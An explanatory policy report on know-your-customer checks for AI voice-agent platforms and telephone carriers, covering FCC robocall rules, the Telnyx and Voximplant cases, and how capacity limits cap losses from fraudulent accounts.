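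Checking the identity of whoever opens an account does not establish who else will use the model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Access began to return on 1 July, after the government lifted the order, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough to comply, because the order also covered customers' foreign employees, and people can reach a model through other companies' software.

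Scrapfly, a company outside AI, claims to be much stricter. It rents out tools for web scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, which customers can misuse for fraud or to overload a site. In *Know Your Customer*, the company says it turns down roughly 30% of sign-ups each year. It compares each applicant with company records and examines the payment details, the email domain and the reputation of the internet address. Staff also review what the customer wants to scrape and why. Scrapfly blocks all customers from scraping certain targets, including banks and government portals.

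Scrapfly is advertising its own caution, and it also tells visitors that most sign-ups activate in minutes, which leaves little time for manual review. The 30% refusal rate also doesn't measure how accurate the screening is. If 5 in every 100 applicants were abusers and Scrapfly refused 30, at least 25 of those refused would not be abusers, and some might have lawful plans that Scrapfly doesn't want to serve. Still, a company that asks every applicant what the service is for, and refuses some because of their answers, is checking more than identity.

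### Proposals for computing and cloud providers

The best-known proposals to extend KYC to AI apply to developers of very powerful models, who often rent computing power from cloud companies, rather than to customers of agent and voice platforms. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify any customer that uses as much computing as it took to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The cloud company would record the customer's directors, beneficial owners and purpose, look into anyone the customer sublets the computing to, and report high-risk customers to the government. It could work out how much computing a customer uses from the hours it already bills for each chip, without reading the customer's data.

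Egan and Heim warn that a developer could stay below a threshold by spreading its work over several cloud companies. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers similarly began splitting their money into smaller sums, a practice known as *structuring*. They suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, but note that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

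*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies secure their data centres against theft of AI models, keep records of computing use, verify who their customers are and some of what they do, and cut off customers that break the rules. The proposal focuses on customers running work that costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It leaves out services that offer ready-made AI models, although the paper says the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services.

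In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, identify the customers' beneficial owners, and report those training very large models. The rule would also have covered resellers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected industry to push for changes and foreign governments to worry about privacy and American power over their companies. They also doubted that cloud companies could verify everything the rule would have made them collect, such as a customer's history of security breaches.

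The department planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but didn't. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for reporting of training runs. His 2021 order calling for identity checks on foreign cloud customers remained in effect, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025.

None of these schemes would do much about Harrow Vale. If it spent $300 a month on its agent, its spending would stay far below the $50 million threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the cloud company's customer is usually the model provider or the agent platform, whose servers handle calls for many operators at once. Even a perfect check would identify only that customer, such as OpenAI, and not the operator. Computing use is also a poor sign of this kind of harm, since a scam call uses about as much computing as a reminder call of the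 same length.

The identity checks in the Commerce Department's proposal had no such spending threshold. But they applied only to foreign customers, and only to services that let customers run software of their own choosing, so they would not cover a finished voice agent. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes an alternative in which AI companies check their own users and ask for evidence of responsible use. That is the right place in the chain for Harrow Vale, although BlueDot has in mind dangerous skills such as weapons manufacturing, not cheap phone calls.

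### Whether companies carry out the checks

Rules requiring identity checks work only if companies follow them, and companies have a financial reason not to. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance in a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They wrote to firms that set up companies for clients and asked for the kind of company that hides its owner. International standards require these firms to establish who their clients are.

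The researchers posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random, so any difference in the replies would come from the wording. Some emails came from a low-risk customer in a country with little corruption. Others had obvious warning signs, such as a customer who works in government purchasing in a very corrupt country, or one with possible links to terrorism.

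In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, such as certified copies, and in 22% it didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. These percentages leave out the firms that never answered, some of which may have been refusing by not replying.

The warning signs did not consistently make firms more careful. Firms were less likely to answer a customer who looked corrupt, but those that did answer were less likely to demand certified documents. The hint of terrorism worked better, reducing the number of firms that offered an anonymous company. Reminding firms of the international rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for documents.

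An agent platform also earns money from every customer it approves, and it may be in a worse position than a bank in one respect, because usually no law requires it to check customers. But US banks largely ignored a duty to report large transactions until the authorities began to enforce it. Egan and Heim describe how a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported.

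The shell-company experiment is strong evidence that companies neglect checks when nobody enforces them. But it measured only whether firms asked for documents, and asking wouldn't necessarily have stopped a criminal. Harrow Vale's student, for example, would have promptly sent a certified copy of his passport if asked. The experiment therefore can't show how much the checks would help if every company carried them out.

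Governments have since tried to make ownership easier to verify, with mixed results. In 2016 Britain opened a public register of the people who control companies, but for years it accepted almost anything companies filed. In November 2025 it began requiring directors and controlling owners to prove their identity, with a year's transition for existing companies. This makes it harder to register a company in an invented name, but it wouldn't expose the student, who would pass the check under his real name.

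The United States, by contrast, began collecting the names of beneficial owners in January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the country. An agent platform couldn't have searched that database anyway, since Congress reserved it mainly for authorities and for banks checking their customers. In the European Union, the Court of Justice struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. A 2024 law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. A platform that isn't a bank would probably have to show such an interest too.

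### What the checks cost, and how fraudsters get round them

Thorough checks are expensive. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, cites an estimate that financial firms spent some $20 billion on systems for checking people and businesses in 2025. He believes most of that money goes on repeatedly collecting the same evidence from the same registers. A standard identifier for businesses would help, such as the existing Legal Entity Identifier, which links a company to its parents. But only about three million organisations have one, while a single commercial database lists more than 625 million companies, so a small heating firm almost certainly doesn't have one.

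AI platforms keep their costs down by checking much less. Vapi tells customers that its identity check typically takes one to three minutes, which is long enough to match a face with a passport but not to find out whether a heating company actually does heating repairs.

Even a short check intrudes on privacy. An employee who verifies a company has to hand over an ID, and perhaps a picture of their face, for an account that belongs to the employer. Some developers objected to this when OpenAI introduced its check. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, the outside company that collects them, and promises not to train models on them. Anthropic's staff can still look at the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. BlueDot Impact warns that verification also ties a real name to whatever the person tells the AI. This risk is probably smaller for a firm that sends boiler reminders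 than for someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist.

The checks also exclude honest customers. Retell AI supports ID verification in 83 countries, and customers elsewhere have to ask for individual consideration. A check that looks only for a registration number would reject a British plumber who trades under his own name, because he has no entry in the company register, but it would pass the fraud ring, because Harrow Vale has an entry that goes back six years. Mistakes are hard to correct at OpenAI because staff can't override a result and the company won't give further details of a decision, though it allows retries or appeals in some cases. Anthropic has a form for requesting human review of a failed check.

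Fraudsters can try to forge the documents. In 2024 a reporter at the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a realistic picture of a false ID, from a service called OnlyFake that sold them for $15. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse scans, screenshots and digital IDs, and ask for the physical document in front of a camera. This should stop the cheapest forgeries, and comparing a selfie with the photo on the document makes a stolen passport less useful.

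Checking a customer's face against their passport does nothing to stop a ring that rents a student's identity, because the passport and face are both the student's own. A limit of one account per person, which OpenAI and Retell AI both apply, is more useful here. Retell AI also tries to recognise the same person when they use a different ID. With this limit, the ring has to recruit somebody new for every account it loses, although the same student could still open one account at each of several companies.

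Whether that cost deters anyone depends on how much an account earns before it closes. The low end of Heiding and colleagues' estimate for profitable AI scam calls is $1 an hour per line. Even at that rate, an account with 30 lines would recover the student's $200 in under seven hours. If the platform let a new account run only one line, recovering the $200 would take more than eight days.

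## What telephone companies must know about their callers

Vapi suggests that customers who can't wait for an identity check bring a number from Twilio, which means it relies on Twilio to do the checking. US law gives it some basis for doing so. A rule the FCC adopted in December 2020 requires every *originating provider*, the telephone company that first puts a call onto the public network, to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls. These measures include knowing who the customers are and exercising due diligence over how they use the service.

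The rule doesn't specify which documents to collect or how to check them. The FCC left the method open so that companies could adapt as illegal callers changed their tactics. But a company may not find out that its checks fall short until the FCC accuses it of doing too little, as happened to the provider Telnyx in 2025.

The FCC also requires telephone companies to sign their calls, help trace suspicious ones, and describe their precautions in a public database. A company removed from the database can no longer connect to the US network.

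### What a signature on a call proves

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is called *spoofing*. Since mid-2021, US law has required most telephone companies to sign the calls they send over internet-based equipment, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider attaches a coded statement to the call with the caller's number, the number called, the time and an *attestation*, a grade for how sure the provider is that the caller may use the number shown. The company that delivers the call can check who signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it. Calls that cross older equipment on the way usually lose their signature.

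| Level | What the originating provider vouches for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use the number | The boiler firm shows a number it rents from this provider |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | The firm shows a number it rents from another company |
| C (gateway) | Only where it received the call from | The call came in from a foreign company |

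Even an A covers only the number, not the purpose of the call. If Harrow Vale, the fraud ring's shelf company, rents a US number in its own name, the provider can truthfully give its calls an A. An operator that gets a number through an agent platform doesn't need to spoof one, so attestation does little to stop it. Providers can also give an A carelessly, as Lingo Telecom did for the fake Biden calls of January 2024, although the caller had no right to the number shown.

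It isn't always clear who is signing, either. In July 2026, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) noted that 6,689 database filings reported full or partial use of the system, but the official list of companies authorised to sign had only 2,143 names. The FCC asked whether providers were sharing credentials. If they are, a signature may lead investigators to a company that has never dealt with the caller.

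### Tracing a call to its source

Signatures are more useful after a fraudulent call than before it, because they speed up *traceback*, the process of following a call backwards from company to company. Congress told the FCC to register a single private consortium to run tracebacks, currently the Industry Traceback Group, which is part of the trade association USTelecom.

Suppose Harrow Vale's agent phones a woman in Ohio and poses as her bank. She reports the time of the call and the number on her screen. The group asks her phone company who handed it the call, and the company names a wholesale carrier from its records. The group repeats the question with each carrier until it reaches the company that took the call directly from a customer, and that company identifies the customer. Each provider has 24 hours to answer, so a chain of four could take four days, but a valid signature lets the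 group go straight to the company that signed.

Traceback doesn't require a recording of the conversation, because the companies need only the phone numbers and call times. An operator therefore can't escape it by keeping transcripts from the agent platform. However, traceback leads to an account, which may not identify a person. If the carrier's customer is an agent platform, the platform still has to work out which operator placed the call, and that operator may have signed up under a false name.

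Providers that don't cooperate can lose their connections quickly. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had failed to answer multiple requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). All other providers on the US network had two days to stop accepting their calls.

### The database that providers can't do without

The Robocall Mitigation Database opened in April 2021 and now holds more than 11,000 filings. A provider must give its business details, name at least one individual among its principals, state whether it signs calls, and describe how it keeps illegal callers off its network. It must also promise to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. A company officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury, and anyone can read it.

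A US provider may take calls directly only from companies whose filings are in the database. When the FCC removes a company's filing, every other provider must refuse that company's calls or risk a penalty. In *Voxbeam Telecommunications Inc* (2026), the FCC proposed fining Voxbeam $4.5 million for apparently bringing in calls from a foreign provider that wasn't in the database.

A filing is only a company's own account of its precautions, and the FCC has had trouble keeping non-compliant providers off the list. It removed 1,203 of them in a single order in August 2025, according to an FCC footnote reproduced in TCPAWorld's *Telnyx tells FCC to back off* (2025). Some removals follow serious misconduct. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports the removal of a provider that had used deceptive methods. Others start with neglected paperwork, as Voximplant's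 case did.

### When an AI voice platform counts as a voice provider

Voximplant sells a cloud platform on which developers build calling software, including AI voice agents. It reaches the telephone network through other companies, and in a filing it described itself as a voice service provider that gives end users access to calls "via upstream providers". The FCC held it to the same filing rules as a conventional telephone company. Those rules applied because Voximplant's customers could place calls, and the FCC's settlement with the company, *Voximplant, Inc* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

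In 2024, Voximplant missed February and April deadlines to update its filing, then a final one in December. The FCC removed it from the database on 6 August 2025, and Voximplant asked to be reinstated a week later. A settlement dated 8 July 2026 allows it to return without a fine once it appoints a compliance officer and puts new procedures in place.

The removal may not have cut the company off completely. According to the settlement, the Industry Traceback Group has identified Voximplant as the originating provider in 20 tracebacks since the day of its removal. The settlement doesn't give the dates of the calls. If customers placed them after 6 August, other companies were still carrying traffic they should have refused.

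Voximplant now has to collect the following from each business customer:

- its legal name, place of formation and proof of good standing no more than six months old;
- a US tax or business registration number, if it has one;
- a physical address and a working phone number;
- the kind of goods or services it offers, with evidence of a commercial presence such as a website or a shop;
- the name of the person acting for it, and confirmation of that person's authority;
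- a promise in the contract that no court or regulator has ruled against it over robocalls.

Voximplant needs records that support a customer company's name, place of formation, address and phone number. These can be government documents, searches on official websites or reports from commercial databases. The checks cover much more of a business than the government ID that Retell AI and Vapi ask for. Harrow Vale might well still pass them, because it has a real registration, an address, a phone and a website, and the student is its lawful director. The settlement requires Voximplant to report everyone who owns more than 5% of Voximplant itself, but not to find out who owns its customers.

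The FCC wants other platforms to know that the rules may cover them too. In its July 2026 notice on the database, it argues that "voice service" includes dialling platforms, cloud services and call centres, to the extent that they provide voice communications to an end user with North American phone numbers. A company can do this indirectly, without owning network equipment or holding an FCC licence. The FCC presents this reading as a clarification of existing law, though it has asked for comments and a court could disagree.

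On that reading, an agent platform that rents an operator a US number and connects the agent's calls is very probably a voice provider. ElevenLabs's statement that it isn't a telecommunications provider wouldn't settle the matter, because the FCC looks at what a service does, not its commercial name or legal classification. A platform whose operators bring their own Twilio numbers is less likely to count as a voice provider, and a company whose model only generates the agent's replies is less likely still.

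The notice also asks how to tell a company that furnishes voice service from one that is an end user of it. If an agent platform is an end user, the telephone company has to know the platform, but if the platform is a provider, it has to know the operator.

### The case against Telnyx

Telnyx sells businesses internet-based calling and tools for conversational AI. In its case against Telnyx, the FCC claims for the first time that a company broke the know-your-customer rule. The two sides agree on little about what the rule requires.

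On 6 and 7 February 2024, more than a dozen FCC staff and some of their relatives received a recorded message from a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team". One person pressed 1 to speak to somebody and was told to pay $1,000 in Google gift cards to stay out of jail. The calls came from two Telnyx accounts in the name of MarioCop.

*FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, sets out the FCC's case against Telnyx. Telnyx had collected a name, an email address, a physical address and an IP address for each account, but no phone number, and hadn't independently verified any of it. The physical address was a Sheraton hotel in Canada, while the IP addresses were British. The FCC said getting access was "as simple as making up a fake name and address" and acquiring an email address that wasn't free. Telnyx had also accepted payment in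 bitcoin, but the FCC didn't count that as a violation.

No rule set a penalty for failing to know a customer, so the FCC used the penalty for taking calls from companies outside the database. It proposed a fine of $4,492,500, or $2,500 for each of the 1,797 calls from the two accounts. It added that Telnyx had probably also failed to know every other customer it had signed up in the same way, but it didn't pursue those cases because it hadn't investigated them further.

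Telnyx's lawyers, Martin, Daniels and colleagues (2025), replied that the company had caught the caller itself. They said it had flagged the first account in a routine review of new users, shut the customer down within 17 hours and voluntarily told the FCC. They also said that only 1,117 of the calls had connected, that Telnyx blocks about half of all attempted sign-ups, and that only about 0.2% of its customers ever face a traceback request. They called MarioCop a sophisticated attacker who had somehow obtained private phone numbers of FCC staff.

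The speed of the shutdown counts in Telnyx's favour, but the two percentages are weaker evidence. Blocking half of sign-ups shows that Telnyx screens people, but not how many of those it blocks are fraudsters or how many fraudsters it lets in. The 0.2% figure is a poor measure of abuse because the Industry Traceback Group can trace only a tiny sample of suspicious calls, so few abusive callers prompt a traceback.

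Telnyx and the FCC also disagree about what the rule requires. Telnyx argues that the rule requires a provider's measures to be effective as a whole, and mentions knowing customers only as one of those measures. It also argues that one caller who slips through can't prove a violation, because the FCC said when it adopted the rule that it didn't expect perfection. The law firm HWG LLP reads the FCC's notice to mean that a provider can't accept a customer's details without checking them, and that quickly spotting and blocking illegal calls doesn't make up for failing to check.

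The MarioCop accounts don't show whether it is better to check customers' identity or monitor their behaviour. Asking for a phone number, or asking a question about the hotel, might have put off a casual fraudster, but it might not have stopped someone who had obtained the private numbers of government officials and could presumably have bought a prepaid phone. Monitoring did stop the calls, but only after hundreds of people had answered them.

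Telnyx's best argument is that it had no fair warning. The only precedent the FCC cited was a settlement published six months after the calls. The FCC's 2026 proposal gives this argument some support, since it is meant to "fill the gap" between the current rule and the rigorous checks the FCC thinks necessary. Still, a company hardly needs a detailed rule to see that it doesn't know a customer if it has only an unverified name and a hotel address. The fair-warning argument is stronger against the size of the penalty than against the accusation.

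Telnyx also warned that the fine would discourage other companies from reporting abuse on their own networks. The FCC treated Telnyx's voluntary report as a reason not to raise the fine, but didn't lower the fine because of it. A provider that finds similar abuse might decide it is safer to close the account without reporting it.

The case was still open in late February 2026, when Telnyx described it to the Supreme Court in the *Brief of Telnyx LLC as Amicus Curiae* by Martin, Crown and colleagues (2026), filed in another company's case. No final order appears to have followed by early December. Telnyx says in the brief that because of the accusation, it lost a significant number of customers and two industry bodies suspended it. One of them, the Industry Traceback Group, took about a year to readmit it according to the brief, but Communications Daily's *Telnyx* (2025) dates the readmission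 to April 2025, only two months after the notice. The FCC has also listed Telnyx among the "bad actors" against which it has taken action, and refused to remove the reference when Telnyx objected that nobody had ruled against it.

### Fines that don't bind

Telnyx's brief supported AT&T and Verizon, which were challenging fines over their handling of customers' location data. The two carriers argued that the FCC's process violated the right to a jury trial, because the agency investigates a company, decides whether it is guilty and sets the penalty without a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court had stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, from imposing fraud penalties through a similar process.

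The Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026, but its reasoning made the agency's fines look weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's process for issuing fines is constitutional because the fines aren't binding. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue. It must prove the case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one, and the FCC's findings carry no weight. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest or late penalty, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

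Telnyx therefore lost its constitutional argument, but it now has a clear right to ignore any fine it receives. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial, and notes that the Justice Department might decline to bring some of the cases. However, litigation is expensive, and an unpaid fine still hurts a company's reputation.

Removal from the database has become a stronger sanction than a fine. The FCC can order it without a jury, and other telephone companies carry it out within days. But removal stops the calls of all the provider's customers, including boiler firms and hospitals, while a fine leaves the service running.

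### What the FCC proposed in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted a notice asking whether to replace its open-ended duty with specific checks. An originating provider would have to obtain a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and an alternative phone number from each new or renewing customer before giving them access. High-volume customers would also have to state what they want the service for and give the IP address they will call from.

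The provider would then have to verify these details, for instance with a copy of an ID. For a high-volume customer, it would also check company formation records, proof of good standing, independent evidence of the address and signs that the business is real, and confirm that the phone number works. The FCC hasn't settled what "high volume" means. One option in the notice is more calls than an individual or a small business would typically make.

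The FCC has tentatively concluded that certain red flags should prompt a closer look:

- an address that belongs to a virtual office, a registered agent, a private home or an unrelated business;
- no visible commercial presence, or a website that is new or looks like an unedited template;
- a recently created email address;
- no registration in the state where the company claims to be;
- payment by untraceable means, such as cryptocurrency.

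MarioCop and Harrow Vale would have raised red flags on this list, but honest start-ups would raise some of the same ones. A red flag obliges the provider to investigate, and the quality of the screening would depend on how the provider responds.

Under the notice, a provider might also have to recheck a customer that has already passed if its traffic changes suspiciously, for example when a dormant account starts placing large numbers of calls or a US company's calls start coming from a foreign IP address. The FCC suggests contacting the customer, comparing its details with outside records or asking for a financial statement. The alternative, a routine yearly check, would cost more and could miss a ring that buys a verified company between checks. Providers would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves, to match the time limit for prosecuting some illegal calls.

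The FCC asks whether telephone companies should collect more information from customers that use dialling platforms with weak checks of their own. Such a requirement could affect agent platforms, even those that aren't voice providers. A carrier might then treat a customer's choice of such a platform as a risk factor, which would give the platform a commercial reason to improve its checks.

#### A penalty for every call

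The FCC proposes a base penalty of $2,500 for every illegal call that results from a failure to know a customer, the same figure it used against Telnyx. It argues that a penalty per call would increase with the harm, while a penalty per customer would be the same whether the customer placed ten calls or a million.

Telnyx had already objected to this method in its own case, arguing that a provider checks a customer once, at sign-up, while the caller determines how many calls follow. Two companies that make the same mistake could therefore owe very different amounts. That's true, but the provider can limit how many calls a new account places. An AI account that runs 30 two-minute calls at a time could place 15,300 in the 17 hours that Telnyx took to act, for a base penalty of about $38 million. An account with one line could place 510, for about $1.3 million.

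#### A safe harbour for automated screening

The FCC also asks whether some providers should be exempt from penalties even if an illegal caller gets through. It mentions providers that follow a set of baseline checks, use an accredited outside company to verify identities, or have AI or other automated systems that identify bad actors and prevent illegal calls.

A *safe harbour* of this kind would answer the complaint that nobody knows how much checking is enough. The version based on baseline checks would be the easiest to apply, because a company either collected the documents or didn't. But it would also protect a provider that collected the student's passport and then ignored everything that happened on the account. The version for automated systems is meant to reward results, but it would apply only when a system had let an illegal caller through. Somebody would then need the system's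 error rates to judge whether it was effective in general. Telnyx's lawyers made much the same argument for its system, but their figures on blocked sign-ups and tracebacks can't show whether it was effective.

#### Objections, and where the proposal stands

Parts of the industry were complaining about the existing rule before the proposal appeared. Communications Daily's *Settlement Unlikely in Telnyx Robocall NAL* (2025) reports that other voice providers strongly opposed the Telnyx fine, and that there was a widespread view that the FCC needed to explain what knowing a customer involves. Detailed requirements would address that complaint but give up the flexibility that Telnyx also defends. That flexibility matters because fraudsters would know exactly what to prepare if the FCC required a fixed list of documents.

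Cost is the other difficulty. The FCC expects the extra expense to be minimal because many providers already make such checks. That seems optimistic for small companies, which would have to verify addresses, store ID numbers securely for years and investigate red flags. In its notice, the FCC asks how to reduce the burden on them and protect the personal data they would hold.

The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. In November it adopted different rules that require internet-based telephone companies to provide new national security certifications before they get direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The FCC voted on 19 November to shut out three Chinese state carriers, according to Mack's (2026) *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. Those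 measures govern which telephone companies can get numbers, not what the companies must know about the businesses that call from them.

### Whether robocalls have fallen

The total number of robocalls has changed little. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 (when the signing rules and the database began), and 52.8 billion in 2024. These figures include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* puts illegal robocalls alone at billions a month, which would be a large part of YouMail's monthly average of about 4.4 billion for 2024.

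Complaint figures are more hopeful. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell from about 3.4 million in the year to September 2021 to 1.1 million in the year to September 2024. Illegal calls may have fallen while lawful ones increased, or people may have grown tired of complaining. Neither set of figures separates the effect of customer checks from that of call blocking, signatures or lawsuits.

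The clearest success came from cutting off a known operation. One ring placed more than five billion car-warranty calls in three months of 2021. In July 2022 the FCC ordered US providers to stop carrying its traffic, and it later reported that car-warranty robocalls had dropped by 99%. Yet YouMail's total for all robocalls rose to about 55 billion the following year, so calls from others more than offset the drop.

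The Industry Traceback Group ran roughly 3,000 tracebacks a year in the early 2020s, or about one for every 17 million robocalls. It picks examples from large campaigns, so one traceback can identify the source of millions of calls, but a caller who places only a few hundred is unlikely to be traced.

It is harder to measure how many illegal calls carry a valid signature. Monthly figures from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, show that fewer than half of calls on its customers' networks still had a signature on arrival in 2024, and that suspected robocalls turned up at every attestation level, including A. Its customers aren't a representative sample of the whole network, and a call that looks like a robocall isn't necessarily illegal. Better figures on individual providers may come from a scorecard that the FCC proposed in September 2026 to measure how effectively each one tackles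 illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

### What AI platforms can borrow from the telephone rules

The telephone rules already apply to many rented agents, because an agent that calls someone in the United States needs a company to put the call on the network. The rules also affect criminals who don't use an agent platform, because a calling kit like CallFlow would still need a provider in the database to accept any calls it made to Americans.

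AI companies could copy traceback fairly easily. A platform could record which operator's account each call came from, and a model provider could record which platform sent each request. Neither would need to store the conversation. The hashed user IDs that Anthropic recommends could serve this purpose, but Anthropic leaves them optional. By contrast, a telephone company that can't answer a traceback request risks disconnection.

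The database would be much harder to copy. It works because calls have to pass between phone companies, all of which must refuse calls from unlisted companies. Model providers have no such duty, so one can serve an agent platform that another has just expelled. A criminal can also download an open-weight model, which is published for anyone to run, and then no supplier can cut them off. Agents that fill in forms or send messages on websites don't use the telephone network, so there is no number to sign and no chain of carriers to follow.

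An agent platform can know far more about a customer than a telephone company can. Telnyx had to judge MarioCop by a hotel address, an IP address and a pattern of calls. If MarioCop had rented an AI agent to speak on its calls, it would have had to write instructions telling the agent to introduce itself as the FCC's Fraud Prevention Team, and the platform could have read them before the first call.

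## Limiting what a new customer can do

A reviewer can reject an agent instructed to pose as the FCC. A more careful fraudster would pass the identity check, submit a script about boiler reminders and change it after approval. *Graded access* limits how much harm that fraudster can do. A new account starts with a low capacity limit, which the platform raises as it verifies the customer more thoroughly or as the customer builds a clean record.

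### How many calls get through

The exposure from an abusive account is roughly:

**calls before cut-off = simultaneous calls × calls per line per hour × hours until detection**

Telnyx says it took 17 hours to shut down the first MarioCop account. If each call takes three minutes, one line could place 340 calls in that time, and 20 lines could place 6,800.

The estimated loss is the number of calls multiplied by the share that succeed and by the average loss per victim. Nobody has good figures for the last two, so this estimate assumes that one call in 1,000 succeeds and that each victim loses $1,000. The account with 20 lines would then take about $6,800 from seven people, while the account with one line would take $340 on average. These assumptions probably overstate the fraudster's takings, because they imply $20 an hour per line before costs, whereas Heiding and colleagues estimated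 a profit of $1 to $3.

Because the formula multiplies the number of lines by the detection time, cutting an account from 20 lines to one prevents as many calls as cutting the detection time from 17 hours to 51 minutes. The cap is much easier to achieve because it is a setting in the platform's software, while catching fraud within 51 minutes overnight requires night staff or a very reliable automatic check.

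But the formula treats the detection time as fixed, which is wrong if the platform waits for complaints. Suppose one call in 200 leads to a complaint, the platform opens a review after ten complaints, and the review takes 12 hours. An account with fewer lines makes calls more slowly, so it takes longer to reach ten complaints.

| Account | Calls before the tenth complaint | Calls during the review | Total |
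|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lines, 12-hour review | 2,000 | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| 1 line, 12-hour review | 2,000 | 240 | 2,240 |
| 20 lines, 1-hour review | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |

Here the cap prevents about two-thirds of the calls instead of 95%, and a quicker review prevents nearly as many. Neither affects the first 2,000 calls. To reduce those, the platform has to make complaining easier or look for misuse without waiting for complaints.

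A lower cap therefore helps most when the delay is long and doesn't depend on volume, for instance when a victim's report takes two weeks to travel from the bank to the police to the platform. Long delays are common in text fraud. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of messages that British phone users reported as spam, found that the phone numbers scammers used had a median lifetime of 48 days. Even at 100 messages a day, a scammer would send 4,800 messages from a number that lasted that long.

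### What a platform can restrict

A cap on simultaneous calls slows an abuser down, and a daily cap stops the account from running all night. Limiting how many phone numbers the customer gets also helps. Once call-blocking apps label a fraudster's only number as spam, the fraudster reaches fewer people, but a fraudster with fifty numbers can keep switching.

Some telephone companies limit whom a trial customer can call. Bandwidth's *Build free trial* allows five simultaneous calls, but only to the customer's own verified mobile, so the customer can test an agent thoroughly without being able to defraud anyone else with it. As an intermediate step, an agent platform could let a new operator answer incoming calls or call back people who had just filled in a form, but not upload a list of 200,000 numbers.

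Prepayment makes disposable accounts more expensive. *Clues in Tweets* (2022) tested three bulk-texting services with known spam and found that they blocked only 6% to 17% of it. The paper noted that an attacker could register many trial accounts, but that a minimum deposit of $20 made abuse harder. A deposit that small won't deter a fraud ring that expects to take hundreds of dollars per account, and it costs nothing to someone paying with a stolen card. A larger deposit, refundable after a few months without misuse, would deter more abuse but also tie up an honest firm's cash.

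A platform can also have an employee read the first script. That works only if later changes trigger another review, since otherwise a customer could get a boiler reminder approved and replace it with a bank impersonation an hour later. Releasing calls in stages lets the platform check what the agent actually does. Of 2,000 planned calls, it might release 50, check the transcripts and complaints, and then release the next 200. If one scam call in 1,000 succeeds, the first batch would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of claiming a victim.

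### The limits that platforms publish

Voice-agent platforms already limit new accounts, but mostly let customers pay to lift the limits. The table draws on Vapi's *Understanding Call Concurrency* and *Free number*, Retell AI's *Understand concurrency & limits*, Bland's *Billing & Plans* and, for comparison, Telnyx's *Account setup*.

| Company | Starting limit | How the limit rises |
|---|---|---|
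| Vapi | 10 simultaneous calls; 10 outbound calls a day from Vapi's free numbers | Buying more lines; importing a number from a telephone company |
| Retell AI | 20 simultaneous calls in each workspace | Buying more lines; paying a surcharge for bursts of up to 60 |
| Bland | 10 simultaneous calls and 100 calls a day | Paid plans, up to 100 simultaneous calls and 5,000 a day; no limits for enterprise customers |
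| Telnyx (paid, unverified) | 5 simultaneous calls, 10 calls an hour and 100 a day | Verification |

Vapi says it limits simultaneous calls to keep its computers reliable for everyone, and a customer can raise the limit immediately without contacting support. The daily cap on free numbers is an anti-abuse measure, but Vapi recommends importing a number from Twilio, Vonage or Telnyx to avoid it. Twilio's *Voice limitations and edge cases* gives a default of one new call a second, or 3,600 an hour, so for a customer who imports a Twilio number, Vapi's limit of ten simultaneous calls would be the tighter one.

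Retell AI names misuse as a reason for its limits, but its quota applies to each workspace, so an account with several workspaces gets several quotas. With bursts switched on, a single workspace could place 20,400 three-minute calls in 17 hours. The $0.10-a-minute burst surcharge adds $0.30 to each extra call, which wouldn't deter a fraudster who expects to take $1 per call.

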